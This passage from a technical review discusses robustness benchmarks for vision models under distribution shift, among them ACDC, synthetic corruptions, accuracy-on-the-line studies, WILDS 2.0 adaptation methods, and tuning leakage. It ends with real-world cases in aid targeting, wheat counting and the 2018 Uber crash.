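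ACDC's rules also allow differences between papers. Mata and colleagues report scores on the 2,000 test images. *ICM* (2026), which proposes a method for classes that are hard to tell apart in bad weather, uses the validation images to choose settings and compare variants of the method. This keeps the test images out of tuning but still requires 406 labelled images from the target domain. Papers also differ in the networks they use. For example, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) applies its method to DeepLabv2, DAFormer and HRDA.

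### Whether artificial corruptions can replace real weather

Recording and labelling ACDC took a great deal of work. Researchers could instead test models on Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 artificial corruptions from COCO-C, if this gave the same information.

SemSegBench, the segmentation part of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, covers 76 trained models. Like DetecBench, it focuses on each model's worst result under corruption at severity 3. As in detection, transformer backbones did better than convolutional ones, but the number of parameters mattered little. InternImage, one of the most robust designs, still lost a lot of accuracy. Worst-case results on Cityscapes and the more varied ADE20K were only weakly correlated, so a model's robustness on one dataset is a poor predictor of its robustness on another.

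As part of the same project, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial corruptions with ACDC in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* and concluded that the corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone trained on Cityscapes. They tested the models on ACDC and on corrupted Cityscapes validation images, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

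| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average is a fairly good guide, and artificial snow is a better one, although it looks different from real snow. Artificial fog is a poor guide to real fog. Even after the best linear rescaling, it reduces the error in predicting a model's score in real fog by only 6%, compared with 50% for snow. The low figure for night is expected because the brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. None of the 15 corruptions imitates night, the condition in which models do worst.

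A high correlation also does not measure the size of the loss. Imagine three models that score 78, 80 and 82 on clean images, 60, 65 and 70 on corrupted ones, and 35, 40 and 45 on ACDC. The correlation between the last two sets of scores is exactly 1, and both sets rank the models in the same order. But the models lose 12 to 18 points on the corrupted images and 37 to 43 on ACDC. Agnihotri and colleagues limit their conclusion in one place to "relative analysis", which fits this example. But their paper and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* both also argue that researchers need not capture images with real shifts at all, which the correlations do not support.

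They may also partly reflect general ability, since a better network tends to score higher on every test. Correcting for clean performance, as Mao and colleagues do for COCO-O, would help to separate out this effect. The 26 models include six sizes of one design and five of another, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated designs would.

The comparison covers models with ordinary training, and the relationship might not hold for a method designed to do well on the corruptions. The model trained on Foggy Cityscapes, for example, did no better in real fog than an ordinary one. Artificial corruptions are therefore reasonable for a first selection among ordinary models, but predicting how far a model's accuracy will fall in fog or at night requires real images.

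### What ACDC leaves out

All ACDC images come from one country and one model of camera, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model would handle unpaved roads, unfamiliar traffic signs or images from a camera that copes better with darkness. Each recording covers only one condition, which makes the results easier to interpret but excludes rain at night, when drivers face both reflections and poor light. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only intense weather, so the scores also do not represent an average winter, when much driving takes place in light rain or thin mist.

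The ACDC score excludes anything outside the 19 classes, including rare objects such as a deer or a fallen branch. These get a fallback label that counts in neither training nor testing, so a model could label a deer in the fog as road without losing points.

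## Whether robustness carries over to other shifts and to real use

A score on ACDC or GlobalWheat-WILDS measures performance under one shift. Developers also want to know whether a model that does better on familiar data will do better on unfamiliar data, and whether a method that helped with one shift will help with another. Researchers have studied both questions by comparing many models across many datasets, mostly for classification.

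### When a better ID score brings a better OOD score

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. The points often lay close to a straight line.

| Shift | R² of the line | Models |
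|---|---|---|
| Small everyday images, new test set gathered the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet, new test set gathered the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Position of rendered objects, new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

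An R² near 1 means that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost exactly, although OOD accuracy can still be much lower. In tests on several of these datasets, changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies, but they still followed the same linear relationship.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues plot $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ instead of the accuracy $A$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

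They also give a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the features follow a normal distribution around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and moves the mean by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

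With thousands of features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and all classifiers fall on one line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% ID accuracy has 76% OOD accuracy, and one with 98% ID accuracy has 92% OOD accuracy.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned. Pretraining can break this condition and make the model more robust, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. That would explain why web-trained detectors score far above the line that Mao and colleagues fitted to older detectors on COCO-O.

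### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour images from different hospitals. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Ordinary random noise also weakened the relationship on small images of everyday objects, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

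Higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can even come with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern became clearer when they trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. They also found inverse relationships to some extent on four of five other datasets.

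Teney and colleagues explain that a pattern can be informative in one domain and misleading in another, like the grass behind the cows in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. A model that relies more on such a pattern gains ID accuracy and loses OOD accuracy. Choosing models by ID accuracy would then miss those with the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked such cases because they sampled too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relationship disappeared from their own results.

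ID and OOD accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated over a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched OOD test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 over a selected 77% of it. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

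A search for negative correlations tends to find some, so the result needs controls. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one set of models and checked the correlation on another set. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, while the images misclassified most often showed almost no correlation. The size of the group with the reversed correlation varied greatly, and in a test on sketches it was only 6% of the images. For a hospital, the practical lesson is to check results for each group of patients, much as checking the IoU for trains reveals failures that mIoU hides in street segmentation.

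Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading OOD datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that, on most of them, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. This suggests that the shifts in these datasets do not penalize models for relying on misleading patterns. Ordinary training may do well on them because they lack the problem that methods such as IRM were designed to solve. A dataset can therefore cause a large loss of accuracy and still be a poor test of those methods.

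Noisy labels are another possible cause of a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with many irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Both conditions are plausible for wealth maps, where displaced coordinates make the labels noisy.

### The evidence for wealth and for detection

Miller and colleagues' table of fitted lines does not include PovertyMap-WILDS or GlobalWheat-WILDS. The best available evidence on wealth prediction is in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2022), which reports in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores for seven training methods on PovertyMap-WILDS. Each score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

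| Training method | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with augmentation | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| ERM without augmentation | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Noisy Student | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| FixMatch | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DANN | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.94, so methods that did worse in the training countries generally did worse in new ones. This is only weak evidence of a linear relationship, because there are just seven methods and most of the spread comes from those that failed in both places. It does suggest that the label noise has not reversed the relationship here. For wheat, Sagawa and colleagues list only three methods, and the one with the best ID score came second on the OOD test.

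For detection, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and four other types of detector trained on COCO. They measured the squared error of the box coordinates on COCO and on Pascal VOC. All the detectors did worse on VOC, and their errors on VOC were roughly linearly related to their errors on COCO.

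They suggest the line appears because the network uses similar features for both datasets. In YOLOv5, 100 combinations of the 512 features account for about 96% of the variation in each dataset, and the two sets of combinations largely overlap (0.855 on a scale from 0 to 1). COCO and VOC both consist of everyday photographs, so the shift between them is mild. Coordinate error also measures only how well the boxes fit, whereas many errors in wheat fields are missed wheat heads.

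Larger shifts can change how models rank, as when RefineNet overtook HRNet on ACDC. A developer can reasonably use in-distribution scores to discard poor models, but needs images from the new conditions to choose among good ones.

### WILDS 2.0 and the use of unlabelled images

WILDS 2.0 directly tests whether methods that help with one shift help with others. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples in all. PovertyMap-WILDS gained about 261,000 satellite images, including 55,000 from the test countries of a typical fold, and GlobalWheat-WILDS gained about 59,000 photographs, including 9,000 from the target domains. They kept the unlabelled images separate from the labelled test images, even where both came from the same domain.

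They chose methods that had already worked on other adaptation tasks. Besides CORAL, they tried DANN, which matches source and target features with a discriminator like AdaptSegNet's. Three methods use pseudo-labels. The simplest, Pseudo-Label, updates them continuously. FixMatch creates them from slightly altered images and trains the model to predict them on heavily altered copies. Noisy Student instead finishes training one model before using it to label images for the next. SwAV first trains without labels, by sorting images into clusters and encouraging altered copies of an image to fall into the same one.

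The table gives out-of-distribution scores. The wealth and wheat scores use the usual WILDS metrics. The tumour scores are plain accuracy, and the land-use scores are accuracy in the worst region. A dash means that Sagawa and colleagues did not run the method on that dataset.

| Method | Wealth | Wheat | Tumours | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 0.50 | 50.5 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
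| ERM with augmentation | 0.49 | – | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 0.36 | – | 77.9 | 34.1 |
| DANN | 0.33 | – | 68.4 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | – | 42.7 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 0.30 | – | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 0.42 | 49.3 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 0.45 | – | 91.4 | 36.3 |

Noisy Student and SwAV clearly helped with tumours and land use, but no method beat ordinary training (ERM) on wealth or wheat. By contrast, when Sagawa and colleagues adapted a classifier from photographs to sketches on an older benchmark, every method they checked except CORAL beat ERM.

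On wealth prediction, the methods also lowered scores in the training countries, so poor transfer was not the only problem. CORAL and DANN probably removed useful information by matching features across countries. Pseudo-labels are also harder to use in regression. A classifier's predictions can be filtered by confidence, but a model that outputs only a single number for wealth provides no confidence score to filter by.

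The wheat results are a weaker test of pseudo-labels than they seem. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation, because cropping or rotating a photograph also changes the correct boxes. Noisy Student therefore ran without the augmented images it normally depends on. The winners of the wheat competitions combined pseudo-labels with heavy augmentation and adjusted the boxes to match. Pseudo-Label's loss of 7.8 points on wheat is also uncertain, because its scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over repeated runs.

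The timing of pseudo-labels may matter across tasks. Noisy Student, which generates pseudo-labels only after its teacher is trained, did better than FixMatch, which updates them from the start of training. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that these early updates hurt performance. Self-training methods for GTA5-to-Cityscapes address the same problem by changing the teacher slowly and giving a low weight to images with uncertain pseudo-labels.

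The unlabelled images contain much more information than these methods extracted. True labels were available for the "unlabelled" land-use images, and training on them raised accuracy in the worst region to 58.7%, compared with 37.8% for Noisy Student. A similar experiment raised the score on wildlife photographs from 32.2 to 44.0, although none of the methods had improved on ERM there.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

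Recent comparisons also give little reason to assume that a method's gains will carry over. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes many of the gains claimed in earlier work on image classification to inconsistent testing. It compares nine methods for combined inputs, such as video with sound, on six datasets with the same backbones, data splits and tuning. It also adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs, which earlier comparisons of these methods left out.

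In segmentation, a model's robustness on Cityscapes also poorly predicts its robustness on ADE20K. Rein performed well on real streets but not under heavy noise. None of these studies tests the same method on all three of wealth maps, wheat fields and streets.

### Guarding against tuning on the test domain

A method can appear to carry over to a new domain because its developers used that domain to choose its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless its developers say how to choose the settings. The benchmarks differ considerably in how settings are chosen.

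| Benchmark | Labelled images for choosing settings | Images for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap-WILDS | Four or five other unseen countries | Separate unseen countries |
| GlobalWheat-WILDS | Asia and Sudan | North America and Australia |
| GTA5-to-Cityscapes | Usually the 500 Cityscapes validation images | The same 500 images |
| GTA5 alone | No separate real dataset, so often the test datasets | Validation images from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary |
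| ACDC | 406 images from the same conditions and country | 2,000 images with hidden labels |

WILDS has the strictest rule on tuning. Sagawa and colleagues followed it in all their experiments, using the validation domains to choose both the settings and when to stop training. But the labels of the WILDS test images are public, so the rule depends on researchers' honesty. ACDC's server prevents direct tuning on the test images, but developers can still tune on the target domain through the validation images. The two GTA5 protocols have neither such a rule nor such a server.

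Separate validation domains work well only if they resemble the test domains in the right ways. In an extreme case, a genetic dataset Koh and colleagues considered for WILDS, models that did better on the validation cell type tended to do worse on the test cell type across repeated training runs. They left that split out of the benchmark partly for this reason.

Researchers can also change the split for good reasons and produce scores that look like official results but are not comparable with them. Vadlamani and colleagues merged the validation and test countries of one PovertyMap fold because they needed more countries to study their correction method. Their model's overall r was 0.87 on held-out places in the training countries and 0.83 in the ten merged countries. This drop is close to the one in the original results, but it comes from one fold and a different set of target countries.

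A pretrained backbone can be a less visible source of leakage, because it may already have learned from images like those in the test. A separate validation set does not prevent this. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not cover pretrained weights.

### Real shifts that cause no loss

Some shifts hardly affect accuracy. Koh and colleagues considered BDD100K for WILDS but left it out for this reason. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as bicycles, trucks and traffic lights, appear in an image.

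| Shift | Training images | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 64,993 from day and night | 87.1% | 89.7% (outside daytime only) |
| Location | 53,277 from New York | 87.9% | 86.9% (California) |

Accuracy was higher outside daytime than on the mixed images, and it fell by only one point from New York to California. The first result is less surprising given that about half of the training images were also taken outside daytime, which makes this a subpopulation shift.

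Robustness also depends on the task. Koh and colleagues suggest that recognizing a car by its tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around it in the dark, and conclude that detection and segmentation are better tests for driving. Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors only on daytime BDD100K images and measured a 28% lower AP at night. Models can therefore seem robust or fragile on the same dataset, depending on the required output and the training images.

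The WILDS paper also describes shifts in product and restaurant reviews, police records and genetic data that caused no clear drop in performance or gave unreliable results. The benchmark leaves these shifts out, so its average drop is not an estimate of what a developer should expect from a new shift.

If three out of ten real shifts lowered accuracy by 20 points and the other seven lowered it by 1 point, the average loss would be 6.7 points, but a benchmark built from the three harmful shifts would show a loss of 20. A new method that gained 4 points on each harmful shift and lost 2 on each of the others would look like a clear improvement on this benchmark, although it would lower average accuracy over all ten shifts by 0.2 points. It may still be the right choice if the harmful shifts are also the dangerous ones. To find out, developers would need to test methods on the milder shifts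 as well and know how often each kind occurs.

### Evidence from aid, farming and driving

The best-documented use of wealth prediction is a cash-aid programme in Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme. It used wealth estimates from satellite images to choose the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). A second model then used mobile-phone records to select the poorest subscribers in those cantons. The researchers had trained that model on survey answers from phone users in Togo.

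Researchers compared phone-based targeting with other ways of choosing aid recipients in Togo, using surveys to determine who was actually poor. Phone-based targeting reduced the number of poor people wrongly left out by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic options the government had considered. It would have left out 9% to 35% more poor people than methods based on a complete register of households, but Togo had no such register. A model's usefulness therefore depends on the available alternatives as well as its accuracy.

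This is good evidence that imperfect predictions can be useful in an emergency, but we can learn little from it about PovertyMap-WILDS. The comparison mainly tested the phone model, which was trained on local data, not a satellite model in an unseen country. Aiken and colleagues do not connect their results to a benchmark score.

*Ear density estimation from high resolution RGB imagery using deep learning technique* (Madec, Jin and colleagues, 2019) compares a Faster R-CNN with manual counting in a wheat field trial. It reports *heritability*, the share of the variation in counts that comes from genetic differences between varieties. Breeders use this to judge whether differences in counts reflect the varieties or just the plots they grew in. Heritability was about 85% for both methods, so the detector was about as useful as manual counting for comparing varieties. But the detector was trained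 on images from similar conditions, and the trial predates GlobalWheat-WILDS, so the result does not show how useful a detector with 51% accuracy on new continents would be.

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's perception system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and so failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

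One crash cannot show how often such errors occur, and the car used radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. But the crash does show that a system can repeatedly classify the same person differently from one moment to the next, which mIoU cannot measure because it treats every image separately.

None of these three cases links a benchmark score to results in real use. That would require testing several models with different benchmark scores in the same field trial. Breeders could do this most easily, by running several detectors on the same plots and checking which detectors' counts lead to the same choice of varieties as manual counts.
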